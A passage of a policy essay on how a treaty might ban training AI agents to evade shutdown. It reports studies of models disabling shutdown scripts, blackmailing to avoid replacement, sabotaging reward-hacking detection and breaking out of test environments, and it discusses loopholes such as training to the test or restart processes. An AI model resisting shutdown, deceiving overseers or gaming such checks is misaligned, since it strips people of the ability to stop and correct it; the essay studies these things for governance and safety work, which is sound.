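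In that version, the researchers had not told the models to allow the shutdown. When they added that instruction, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the researchers told the models to accept shutdown even if it interrupted their work. It fell to 2 per cent when they told the models that shutdown took priority over everything else.

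A team at Google DeepMind thought that unclear instructions explained the behaviour. Someone had asked the models to solve all the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would make this impossible, without saying which mattered more. The team rebuilt the test and ran it 1,000 times in each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
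| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the problems are finished | 100% |

With the team's clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. The first two rows overstate evasion because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. An agent failed if it tried to submit its answers early or looked inside the shutdown script, even though neither action necessarily evades shutdown.

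Gemini's written reasoning supported the team's explanation. In a third of the failures without an instruction about shutdown, and in 89 per cent of those with the advance instruction, the reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions of its own, which reduced the resistance but did not remove it in every model. Its researchers were surprised to find that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where a developer sets a model's general rules. If the models had just been unsure which instruction took priority, the developer's rule should have helped more than a user's request. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording, confirmed that it worked less well than the team's own, and concluded that models are very sensitive to phrasing.

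The DeepMind results are strong evidence against a fixed drive to survive, at least in the models the team tested. A model with such a drive should have resisted shutdown most when told that a newer model would replace it, and should also have resisted after finishing the problems. The results are weaker evidence that the models had misunderstood the original instructions. An employee who works through a fire alarm, but leaves promptly once the manager says that alarms come before deadlines, may have understood the alarm and given the deadline more weight. A model trained to finish tasks could behave the same way.

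Thorstad adds that the Palisade study used only one kind of task, in which no serious harm was possible, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. The point about Grok 4 holds only when the models are instructed to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs, and an operator who switches off an agent at night may not have given it.

### Blackmail and reward hacking

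Palisade's models had a motive to avoid shutdown because they had work to finish, but some of Anthropic's tests in 2025 removed that motive. In the original scenario, a model working as an office assistant read fictional emails revealing that an employee planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic's Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* gives a rate of 84 per cent for a version of this scenario in Anthropic's system card, and Quartz quotes the company's admission that every snapshot of the model it tested "can be made to act inappropriately" to preserve itself.

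Aengus Lynch and colleagues then ran similar scenarios on sixteen models from several developers for *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one version, the model had no assigned goal and learned from the emails that its replacement would have the same priorities. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Rewarding models for finishing tasks doesn't explain this well, because they had no particular task to protect. They may instead have been continuing a familiar story, in which a character who finds compromising emails just before a deadline usually uses them.

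The scenario was also contrived enough for the model to suspect a test. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. The study shows that ordinary models sometimes use threats to evade shutdown, but its percentages are weak evidence of how often they would do so in real work.

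Another Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), deals with training itself. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the developer did not intend, for example by making a test program report success without solving the problem. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks they knew were vulnerable to them. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also worsened in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs.

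When the researchers told the model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating but misbehaved much less elsewhere. How a developer describes the task therefore affects what a model learns from a reward.

This is evidence that reinforcement learning on one kind of task can change behaviour on another, as the argument about obstacles and stop scripts requires. It is not direct evidence about shutdown, and the training was not entirely ordinary, since the researchers had supplied the tricks and chosen tasks where those tricks would work.

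### Escapes in pursuit of a task

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents broke rules to complete a task, though nobody had asked them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company had begun training with reinforcement learning in May and June. Agents without internet access learned to send one another messages by leaving files in a store of software packages. They also made the store fetch web pages for them.

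OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Agents looked for hidden files and grading code, or probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what happened next.

The company later tested the model on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which agents break into a program to retrieve a secret string. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Most had already obtained the right string by cheating, but some had read online that the grader also checked how they had found it, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for this reason. OpenAI's own grader did not check this, so the extra days of hacking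 could not improve their scores.

These agents escaped from a test environment, but they did not evade shutdown. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI began to stop the runs on 19 July, and its account describes no agent that tried to prevent this. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had since deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it.

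The agents came closest to resisting earlier in the month. Security staff rebuilt the package store, which wiped the message board, and by 8 July the agents had made a new board. But they were restoring a tool for their work, and nobody had ordered them to stop running.

The incident supports part of the reward argument, because training strengthened a kind of unwanted cheating and the agents later used similar methods. The system around a model also matters a great deal. On a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. One of OpenAI's remedies is to reward agents for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, which is close to giving an interrupted run the same reward as a finished one.

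Anthropic reviewed its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and published a fuller assessment. In all four, the model was told during a contractor's exercise that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and fifteen systems installed it.

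An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, could not, and then broke into outside systems. This is almost the opposite of shutdown evasion, and it suggests that an agent willing to stop may still be dangerous if it has no safe way to do so.

Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their targets were real. It found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight. In July the company had accepted the models' written statements that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought accepting them had been a mistake, partly because Mythos 5 usually carried on even when researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet. An agent's written reasoning may likewise be unreliable evidence of why it disabled a stop script.

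The search for a cause in training was inconclusive. Anthropic found examples of the biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning runs, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. That counts against the simplest version of the reward argument, in which longer training makes every such fault worse. Adding exercises designed to teach better behaviour did reduce the bias. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions.

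### Three causes and how to tell them apart

The experiments are consistent with at least three explanations for shutdown evasion in models that nobody trained to evade shutdown. The model may have learned that finishing tasks earns reward, it may be imitating human writing, or it may have misread its instructions. Each explanation has different consequences for a clause that depends on what training was "aimed at" and for one that depends on what was "reasonably foreseeable".

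If a reward for finishing tasks causes shutdown evasion, the developer intended the agent to finish tasks, not to evade shutdown. But this cause is the easiest of the three to foresee. Before training begins, the developer can check how much reward an interrupted run receives, whether the exercises include stop scripts, and whether the agent can access them. If interruptions are common, receive no reward, and are easy to prevent, a competent engineer should expect the agent to learn to prevent them.

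Models begin to imitate self-preservation in pre-training, because the text includes people who cling to life and fictional computers that refuse to let anyone disconnect them. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows that such text can affect a model when researchers concentrate it. One model was fine-tuned on answers that treated its continued operation as valuable. When a user asked it for a short note about an account migration while it was working as a university help-desk assistant, it repeatedly recommended that the university keep it available. A judge gave the conversation 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, but the model neither refused nor deceived anyone, so its behavior fell short of shutdown evasion.

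A developer who chooses such answers to produce an agent that refuses to stop is aiming at evasion, unlike one who trains on a large part of the internet, even though the internet contains the same ideas. The second developer is also less able to foresee the effect of its training. It knows that the stories are there, but it can hardly predict which of them will affect an agent's behaviour years later when someone orders it to stop.

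Fine-tuning may strengthen tendencies a model has picked up from text. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 questionnaire study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. That training rewarded answers people liked rather than finished tasks, and the study measured only what the models wrote, not what they did. The Qwen paper similarly warns that when a small model chooses the word KEEP over STOP in its test, this does not prove that the model has any motive to survive.

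If an agent evades shutdown because it misread its instructions, its developer was not aiming at evasion. Customers write vague instructions every day, so a developer can foresee that some agents will misunderstand a stop order. It is less clear that training caused the evasion, because the same model stops reliably when the operator explains what takes priority. A foreseeability clause would have to specify whether developers must train their agents to treat an unclear stop order as binding.

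Researchers could separate the causes by training several copies of one model, changing one thing at a time, and sending each copy the same stop orders. The explanations predict different results:

| Change | If finishing pays | If the agent imitates text | If it misreads instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay interrupted training runs the average for the task | Evasion falls | Little change | Little change |
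| Remove stories about resisting shutdown from the training text | Little change | Evasion falls | Little change |
| Tell the agent plainly that stop orders come first | Some evasion may remain | Some evasion may remain | Evasion disappears |
| Send the stop order after the task is finished | Evasion disappears | Some evasion remains | Evasion disappears |

The DeepMind team made the last two changes, which need no new training. Its results are evidence against imitation as the main cause in the models it tested, but they cannot distinguish a learned habit of finishing from a misreading, because under both explanations a model would obey once the work is done. The first change would distinguish them, but researchers would have to include enough shutdowns in training for the difference in reward to matter and write equally clear instructions for every copy.

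*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* uses another kind of test that could help with imitation. A model considers whether to replace one software system with another, first in the role of the old system and then in the role of the new one. If its recommendation changes with its role while the facts stay the same, unclear instructions and an unfinished task are unlikely explanations. But the test measures a recommendation, and a model that argues for keeping itself might still stop when its operator tells it to.

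The causes may also work together. An agent might get the idea of disabling its off-switch from a story, try it once because an instruction was unclear, and then repeat it because the run earned a high reward. Suppose a developer makes the first change, and its agent evades 20 per cent of stop orders when interrupted runs receive no reward and 2 per cent when they receive the average reward. The reward rule would then account for most of the evasion, wherever the idea came from.

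## Loopholes and over-breadth: seven cases under each wording

Researchers have not settled why agents trained on ordinary tasks sometimes evade shutdown, but a drafter can work out whom each clause would cover. The table applies the three main wordings to seven hypothetical cases. It assumes that "aimed at" applies even when the aim is one of several, that "evade shutdown" describes a tendency, and that a developer has "produced" a model as soon as it exists, even in a laboratory.

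| Case | Purpose clause | Effect clause | Foreseeability clause | Basis of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A state trains an agent to survive removal from other people's computers | Forbids the training, if the computers' owners count as people who may shut the agent down | Forbids the agent once it works, on the same condition | Forbids the training, on the same condition | Argument |
| 2. A company's coding agent learns to disable shutdown scripts to finish tasks | Allows it | Forbids it | Forbids it if experts would have expected the result | Evidence that agents do this, argument about the cause |
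| 3. A safety laboratory trains a model organism | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it | Argument |
| 4. A military or infrastructure system learns to keep working through lost links and hostile tampering | Allows it | Forbids it if it also ignores genuine orders | Forbids it if experts would have expected it to ignore genuine orders | Argument, with indirect evidence |
| 5. A developer stops testing so as not to know | Allows it | Forbids the model if it evades shutdown, but not the failure to test | Forbids the training if experts would have expected evasion | Argument |
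| 6. A third party fine-tunes published weights into an evasive model | Forbids deliberate fine-tuning, allows the publication | Forbids the new model, probably allows the publication | Forbids deliberate or foreseeable results, probably allows the publication | Some evidence about fine-tuning, argument about the publisher |
| 7. A model evades shutdown only when a user asks it to play a part | Allows it | Forbids it if role-play is among the conditions that count | Forbids it if experts would have expected the result | Argument |

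The clauses differ most clearly on the coding agent in case 2. Both would ban the model organism in case 3, which is the wrong result because the laboratory is trying to prevent shutdown evasion.

### Foreign networks and jammed drones

In case 1, an intelligence service trains an agent to hide in a foreign electricity company's network and reinstall itself whenever the company's staff delete it. Most people would say that this agent evades shutdown, and it is the most alarming agent in the table. It could still be lawful under all three clauses if "shutdown" means being switched off by the people responsible for the agent, because those people are the intelligence officers, and the agent may obey them perfectly. A treaty can prevent this only by giving a computer's owner the right to shut down whatever runs on it.

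Case 4 has the opposite problem. A navy trains an underwater drone to finish its patrol if it loses contact and to ignore enemy commands. Nobody wants it to resist the navy's own orders, so the purpose clause allows the training. But the drone may be unable to tell a genuine recall from a forged one. The navy might also cut the link deliberately as a last way of stopping the drone, and the drone would continue its patrol as trained. Thorstad doubts that resisting shutdown is undesirable in every task, and this may be one where some resistance is useful.

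There is indirect evidence that caution about forgeries and disobedience to real orders can go together. Biyani and colleagues ran some of their tests without the digital signature. On one set of programming tasks, the model Fable 5 obeyed every signed stop order but ignored 23 per cent of the unsigned ones. It stopped for only one of 32 forged orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored 4 per cent of unsigned orders on the same tasks but stopped for most forgeries. These models were writing software, not patrolling under attack, but the results suggest that the navy could stay within the effect clause more easily if it gave the drone a reliable way to check who was giving the order.

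### Published weights and role-play

Publishing a model's weights lets other people continue its training. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model for coding and agentic work whose reinforcement learning took four weeks on about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Anyone who wanted a version that evades shutdown could start from the finished weights and skip nearly all of that work.

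The third party in case 6 might also produce an evasive model by accident. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automated search for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that change a model's behaviour on an unrelated subject. They looked for eight such changes, including resistance to shutdown, and found 6,575 sets that worked on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When they tried the sets on five other models, 72 per cent changed the behaviour of all five.

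The study measured single written replies, not actions, so it does not show that the models would disable a script. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning simply made the models more willing to discuss shutdown, whereas the original model often gave a disclaimer or refused.

A foreseeability clause would apply if an expert could have predicted the change. Ye and colleagues gave 21 machine-learning researchers a sample of the sets and asked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because most sets caused several of the behaviours. But 67 per cent of the sets they saw made the model resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten them. The researchers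 learned little from reading the data and would have done better knowing how often fine-tuning has this effect. One leading AI model was right 86 per cent of the time. In 57 per cent of trials it named the behaviour that the set was built to cause, and most of its other correct answers were resistance to shutdown. An inspector might eventually expect developers to have a model check their data in this way before training.

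The company that published the weights is harder to blame, because the model it trained stopped when told to and the evasion came from someone else's training. The words "can easily be modified to exhibit" in the American superintelligence bill would cover the publisher. But if 150 examples can change a model's actions as easily as its writing, those words would cover nearly every model with published weights.

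In case 7, the clauses should distinguish between a story and an action. A model that writes a scene in which a ship's computer refuses to switch off has not evaded shutdown. Neither has an agent that ignores a pretend stop order in a game, provided that it obeys a real one. But if a customer tells an agent to play a computer that refuses to die, and the agent then disables the script that the company's staff use to stop it, the staff have lost control of a real process, even though the agent was playing a role.

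Researchers who test for jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, take a similar view. Under the scoring rules in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a model gets a bad score for giving concrete harmful help even if the user framed the request as role-play. An effect clause should do the same, because a malicious customer can type such a prompt in seconds. The tests would need to include role-play, though the parties might tolerate a higher failure rate there than in ordinary work.

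### Calling evasion "robustness"

A developer that wants an agent to evade shutdown can describe its aim as persistence or robustness. The label is plausible because good agents do need to recover from crashed programs and broken connections. Suppose a company's robustness training contains 9,000 exercises with such faults and 1,000 that reward the agent for continuing after a signed stop order from its operator. Those 1,000 exercises do not fit the stated aim, because a signed order is not a fault.

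The International Court of Justice ruled on a similar dispute in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Australia had sued Japan over a programme that killed whales under permits "for purposes of scientific research". The whaling convention exempts such research from its limits and lets each government issue its own permits. Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year, roughly double the number in the last years of its previous programme, and set no end date.

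The court held that the purpose of the killing could not depend only on Japan's own view of it. It asked whether the programme's design and scale were reasonable for its stated aims, comparing, for example, the planned sample with the number of whales the fleet caught. It found no evidence that Japan had studied whether other methods could replace some of the killing, and ruled that the permits fell outside the exemption.

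The judgment also allowed mixed aims. Japan could sell the meat to fund research, and its officials could have other motives, but the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed. By the same reasoning, a company could want both a robust agent and fewer complaints about interrupted jobs, as long as robustness alone explained every part of the training. It would not explain the 1,000 exercises with signed stop orders.

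*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* treats it as a serious flaw that the majority called the programme scientific research but held that the killing was not for purposes of research. Yusuf wondered what Japan's purpose was if it was not whaling for profit either. The majority did not need to answer, because the convention's limits applied to any whaling of this kind outside the exemption. The specimen purpose clause, by contrast, applies only if the purpose was evasion. Showing that the exercises did not serve robustness does not quite prove that they aimed at evasion, so an inspector would still have to argue that no other explanation was likely. Drafters could shift this burden by presuming that anyone who rewards an agent for defying genuine stop orders is aiming at evasion.

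A more careful developer might avoid such obvious exercises. Ye and colleagues designed their search to find data whose side effects a reader would not notice, and a company could use the same method to hide its aim. An inspector who read the 150 examples might see only everyday questions. But the search is hard to explain away, because the developer has to generate many candidate sets, train a model on each and keep those that increase resistance to shutdown. Inspectors should therefore examine both the data and how the developer chose them.

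### Passing the test without changing the agent

Relabelling does not help a developer under the effect clause, but training to the test might. If inspectors always send a message that begins "emergency halt", the developer can reward the agent for stopping at those words and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* examines whether researchers can shift a small model's answers about shutdown while preserving its answers on other tasks. Such a shift would be welcome if it carried over to real stop orders, but if it affected only the test questions, the model would pass and remain just as hard to stop.

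An agent may also behave better because it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 95 per cent for one set of standard programming tasks. It was 79 per cent when the researchers inserted stop orders into recordings of real programmers' work, close to the 81 per cent that the judges gave to everyday use. Inspectors could therefore make cheating harder by using recordings that AI developers had not seen. However, the judges' estimates do not show whether the tested agents recognised the tests.

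A simpler trick is to train the agent to stop at any text that looks like a stop order. A developer could pass this way if inspectors counted only missed stop orders. In the tests without signatures, the models that best obeyed genuine orders tended to be the easiest to stop with forged ones. Customers would dislike such an agent, and an attacker could switch off a hospital's scheduling agent by hiding one sentence in an email. Inspectors should include forged orders in the tests and mark the agent down for obeying them.

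Developers could also rely on a narrow definition of "shutdown". If the term covers only the end of the agent's own process, an agent could schedule a task that restarts it in ten minutes and then stop on request. Perez warns that stopping an agentic system at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill, treats stopping the model's computations, cutting off its users and shutting it down as separate powers. A treaty definition should cover the agent and any copies and processes it has started.

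The remaining loophole is to have someone or something else do the evading. A company might sell an obedient agent with a conventional program that restarts it after every shutdown. Or two agents might each prevent the other's shutdown but not their own. The second possibility is plausible, since Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested whether agents would save another model's training run from a cost-cutting system. Defining the "AI system" to include its supporting software and any agents that work with it would cover both cases.

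States can also move the work abroad. To prevent this with nuclear tests, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires each party to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" a nuclear explosion anywhere, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). The same words in an AI treaty would bar a government from paying a laboratory in a non-member country to train its agent. For private developers, Sanders and Casar propose penalties for anyone who tries to circumvent their bill's prohibitions.

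### A stated rate under stated conditions

None of the seven models that Biyani and colleagues tested obeyed every stop order. If one failure is enough to breach the effect clause, the clause bans all seven, including models that failed fewer than four times in a thousand. A drafter could repair this by setting a limit:

> An AI system "evades shutdown" if it fails to stop in more than 1 per cent of the tests described in the Annex.

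The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, is a precedent for tolerating a few accidents. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet side pointed out that a weapon with a predicted yield of 145 kilotons might turn out more powerful. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* explains that the parties therefore allowed one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. A yearly count suits nuclear tests, which are few, but an agent may receive thousands of stop orders a day, so a percentage of orders makes more sense.

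Applying different limits to Biyani and colleagues' results shows how much the choice of limit matters. The signed orders covered three sets of tasks and the unsigned orders covered two. In this comparison, a model passes only if it stays within the limit on every set.

| Highest failure rate allowed on any set of tasks | Models that pass with signed orders | Models that pass with unsigned orders |
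|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 1% | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 5% | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 10% | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

Whether a model passes depends on the test conditions as much as on the limit. Fable 5 passes a 1 per cent limit when orders are signed but fails a 10 per cent limit when they are not. On one set of tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B ignored about 22 per cent of the orders that arrived near the start of a job and 3 per cent of those that arrived near the end. A developer that could choose when the order came would therefore have a good chance of determining whether its model passed. To prevent this, the annex would have to specify the tasks, when orders arrive and how they are checked.

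It would also have to say how many tests are enough. If an agent passes all of 60 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be nearly 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 tests without a failure. Repeated orders during the same task give less information than orders during different tasks, because an agent that fails in one situation may well fail there again.

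Some behaviour has to be scored by a judge, which adds noise. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* reports a self-preservation audit in which one AI model talked to the tested model in 36 scenarios and another scored the transcripts from 1 to 10. When the researchers audited the same model three times on the same scenarios, its average score varied with a standard deviation of about 0.2. That is small, but it could determine whether a model close to the limit passes. Checking whether a process has stopped is more reliable where the test allows it.

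### A licence for research

A lower or higher limit does not help the safety laboratory in case 3, which wants its model to evade shutdown often enough to study. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* deals with habits that a model's ordinary answers may not reveal, such as opposing its replacement only when nobody is monitoring it. Researchers who want to know whether a detection method works need models in which they know the habit is present. A treaty could allow this work by licence:

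> This ban does not apply to Agency-licensed research on preventing shutdown evasion, if the design and scale of the training are reasonable for its stated aims and the model remains isolated.

The word "Agency" matters because the whaling convention let governments license their own whalers and left other states to complain afterwards. An international body should review the plan before training begins. It can borrow the court's question about whether less harmful methods would work, and ask why the laboratory cannot use a small model.

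Most of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found with their small model also worked on one eight times larger, which suggests that small models are often adequate. But among the datasets whose effects no AI auditor predicted, only 53 per cent worked on all five other models. A scientist who studies surprising side effects may therefore need to test larger models directly, and the agency could ask for stricter isolation for larger models.

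The licence should also cover experiments in which evasion is a possible but unwanted result. A researcher who compares different rewards for interrupted runs does not know beforehand which version will evade shutdown. Under the effect clause, that researcher would break the law if any version did.

A student with a 1.7-billion-parameter model cannot wait six months for a committee to grant a licence, so for models that small the treaty could require only advance notice. The treaty would also need to address publication, because a training licence does not control what people do with published data. Ye and colleagues released their datasets so that others could develop ways of predicting side effects, and anyone can download them. A ban on "encouraging" evasion, copied from the nuclear treaty without an exception, might make publishing such data illegal.

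### Shutdown by an authorised person

The electricity company and the navy need a definition of whose orders count. One possibility is:

> "Shutdown" means stopping an AI system, and every copy and process it has started, on the authorised order of its operator, the owner of the computer it runs on, or the national authority.

This wording lets the navy's drone ignore an enemy's forged order and requires the intelligence service's agent to let the electricity company remove it. But the company has no digital signature that the hidden agent would recognise. The treaty should therefore count it as an order when the owner deletes the program or cuts its power. Otherwise the intelligence service could train its agent to treat every attempt at removal as unauthorised.

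Ownership causes a problem in war because a state that captures an enemy's military equipment generally becomes its owner. The navy's drone would then have to obey whoever captured it. Drafters could exclude captured equipment, as long as the exclusion did not also cover an agent that a government planted in a civilian network.

The Kill Switch Act refers to a "lawful instruction to shut down", which leaves room to argue about whether the order was lawful. People sometimes need to argue about this. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic disputed the reasons but withdrew the models from everyone while the dispute continued. An agent should also comply during a dispute, so its duty to stop should depend on who gave the order, not on whether the agent thinks the reasons are good.

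The list of authorised people must not be too short or too long. The definition names the operator and the owner so that a company cannot authorise only its chief executive, who might be asleep when an agent starts deleting files. Perez explains that anyone present may stop an escalator because the danger is easy to see and stopping is generally safe. But letting every customer stop an agent that balances an electricity grid would create a new danger.

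Better authentication would not remove the need for a ban. Biyani and colleagues counted failures in recordings of real developers' work, and about 61 per cent came after the agent had confirmed that the order was genuine.

### When it pays not to know

The developer in case 5 suspects that its agent evades shutdown and cancels the tests that would confirm it. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), the US Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This doctrine could establish that the developer knew about the evasion. It would not establish a breach of the purpose clause, which depends on the developer's aims, because a developer that cancels the tests may be hoping that its agent does not evade shutdown.

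To see how the wordings affect the decision to test, suppose a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its new agent evades shutdown. Testing costs $1 million, repairing the agent costs another $5 million, and the penalty for a breach is $50 million. If the company tests, and repairs the agent if necessary, it expects to pay $2.5 million, which is the cost of the test plus 30 per cent of the repair cost.

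Under the purpose clause, the company saves this money by doing nothing, since accidental evasion is not a breach. It has a reason to keep phrases that suggest intent out of its planning documents, but no legal reason to make the agent safer. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can considerably reduce a model's performance. If so, a careful company could lose customers to a careless one, and the law would not offset that disadvantage.

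Under the effect clause, whether the company tests depends on how likely inspectors are to catch an evasive agent. If they are certain to catch it, the expected penalty for not testing is $15 million, so the company tests. If the chance is only one in ten, the expected penalty is $1.5 million, and not testing is cheaper. The company has a reason to test only when the chance of detection is above one in six.

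If the company's own test counted as proof of a breach, testing would cost $17.5 million on average, because a bad result would bring the penalty as well as the repair. That is more than the company would expect to pay without testing, even if inspectors caught every evasive agent, so it would never test. Developers therefore need time to repair what they find before they are penalized. Under the Kill Switch Act, a minor violation or one caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. The bill also makes voluntary disclosure a factor in setting penalties. A treaty could adopt both provisions, on condition that the company did not use the agent before repairing it.

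A foreseeability clause makes ignorance less useful as a defence, because it does not depend on what the company itself knew. But a company could still avoid liability by choosing a new training method that nobody had studied, since experts would have no basis for predicting its results. The clause would then favour the least understood methods. To prevent this, the treaty should require developers to test any new method on small models first and to treat the results as part of what they could foresee.

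## What would have to be proved, and with what evidence

When one country accuses another of breaching the treaty because a company there sells an agent that evades shutdown, it has to establish two things. It must show that the company did what the clause forbids. It must also show that the government failed to take some reasonable step to stop it, since "prevent" normally requires only diligence. The second part is much the same under every clause, but the first part differs:

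| Clause | What the accuser must show about the company | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It trained a system, and evasion was one of its aims | Reward rules, training data, messages, budgets, witnesses |
| Effect | It produced a system that evades shutdown more often than the parties allow, under conditions they have agreed | The model itself, test results, operating logs |
| Foreseeability | It trained a system, and either aimed at evasion or should have expected it | Published research, the company's earlier tests, its written forecasts |

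### Evidence of an aim

The best evidence of a company's aim is usually its reward rule. A line that adds points if the agent is still running after a stop order is hard to explain innocently, but one that adds points only for finished tasks proves little, because a company could have written it whether it wanted evasion or never thought about it. Inspectors would also count the training exercises that contain stop orders and check which responses earned a reward. Ye and colleagues found that harmful training data can look harmless to reviewers, so inspectors could not rely on reading the data alone.

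Inspectors also have to know that the files they receive are the ones the company used. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research. One is to verify that a developer trained a model on particular data, but the methods need more work. A more practical safeguard is a signed ledger of the company's code. Each entry would contain a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, so inspectors could tell if the company rewrote its reward rule after a complaint.

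Messages and budgets help explain the code. For example, a company might pay a contractor $400,000 for exercises in which an agent keeps working after a stop order, and a manager might write that customers are tired of overnight interruptions. The exercises could be for testing, and the company could deal with the complaints by changing the maintenance schedule. But if the reward rule also gives the agent points for continuing, these innocent explanations become hard to believe.

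A company that expects an inspection will keep such things out of writing, so inspectors also need witnesses. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year.

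An engineer who reports to a foreign inspectorate may face prosecution at home. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would therefore require parties to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and would void contract terms, such as non-disclosure clauses, that forbid such reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the two sides agree beforehand on what a whistleblower may reveal. An engineer could describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but could not simply take the model, data or code.

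Evidence from people and documents matters especially here because counting chips would reveal little. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), AI treaty proposals rely largely on controlling hardware, and earlier work does not establish how little computing power a violation can require before verification fails. Fine-tuning a model to evade shutdown requires very little. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations used in two large models, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

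### The only reasonable inference

If no document or witness reveals the aim, a tribunal has to infer it from what the company or state did. The International Court of Justice applies a strict test in genocide cases. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* explains that an accuser can prove intent directly, with evidence of a plan, or indirectly, with a pattern of conduct from which genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference. The indirect proof fails if one could reasonably infer that an army was trying to drive a group off its land, even if it more likely intended to destroy the group.

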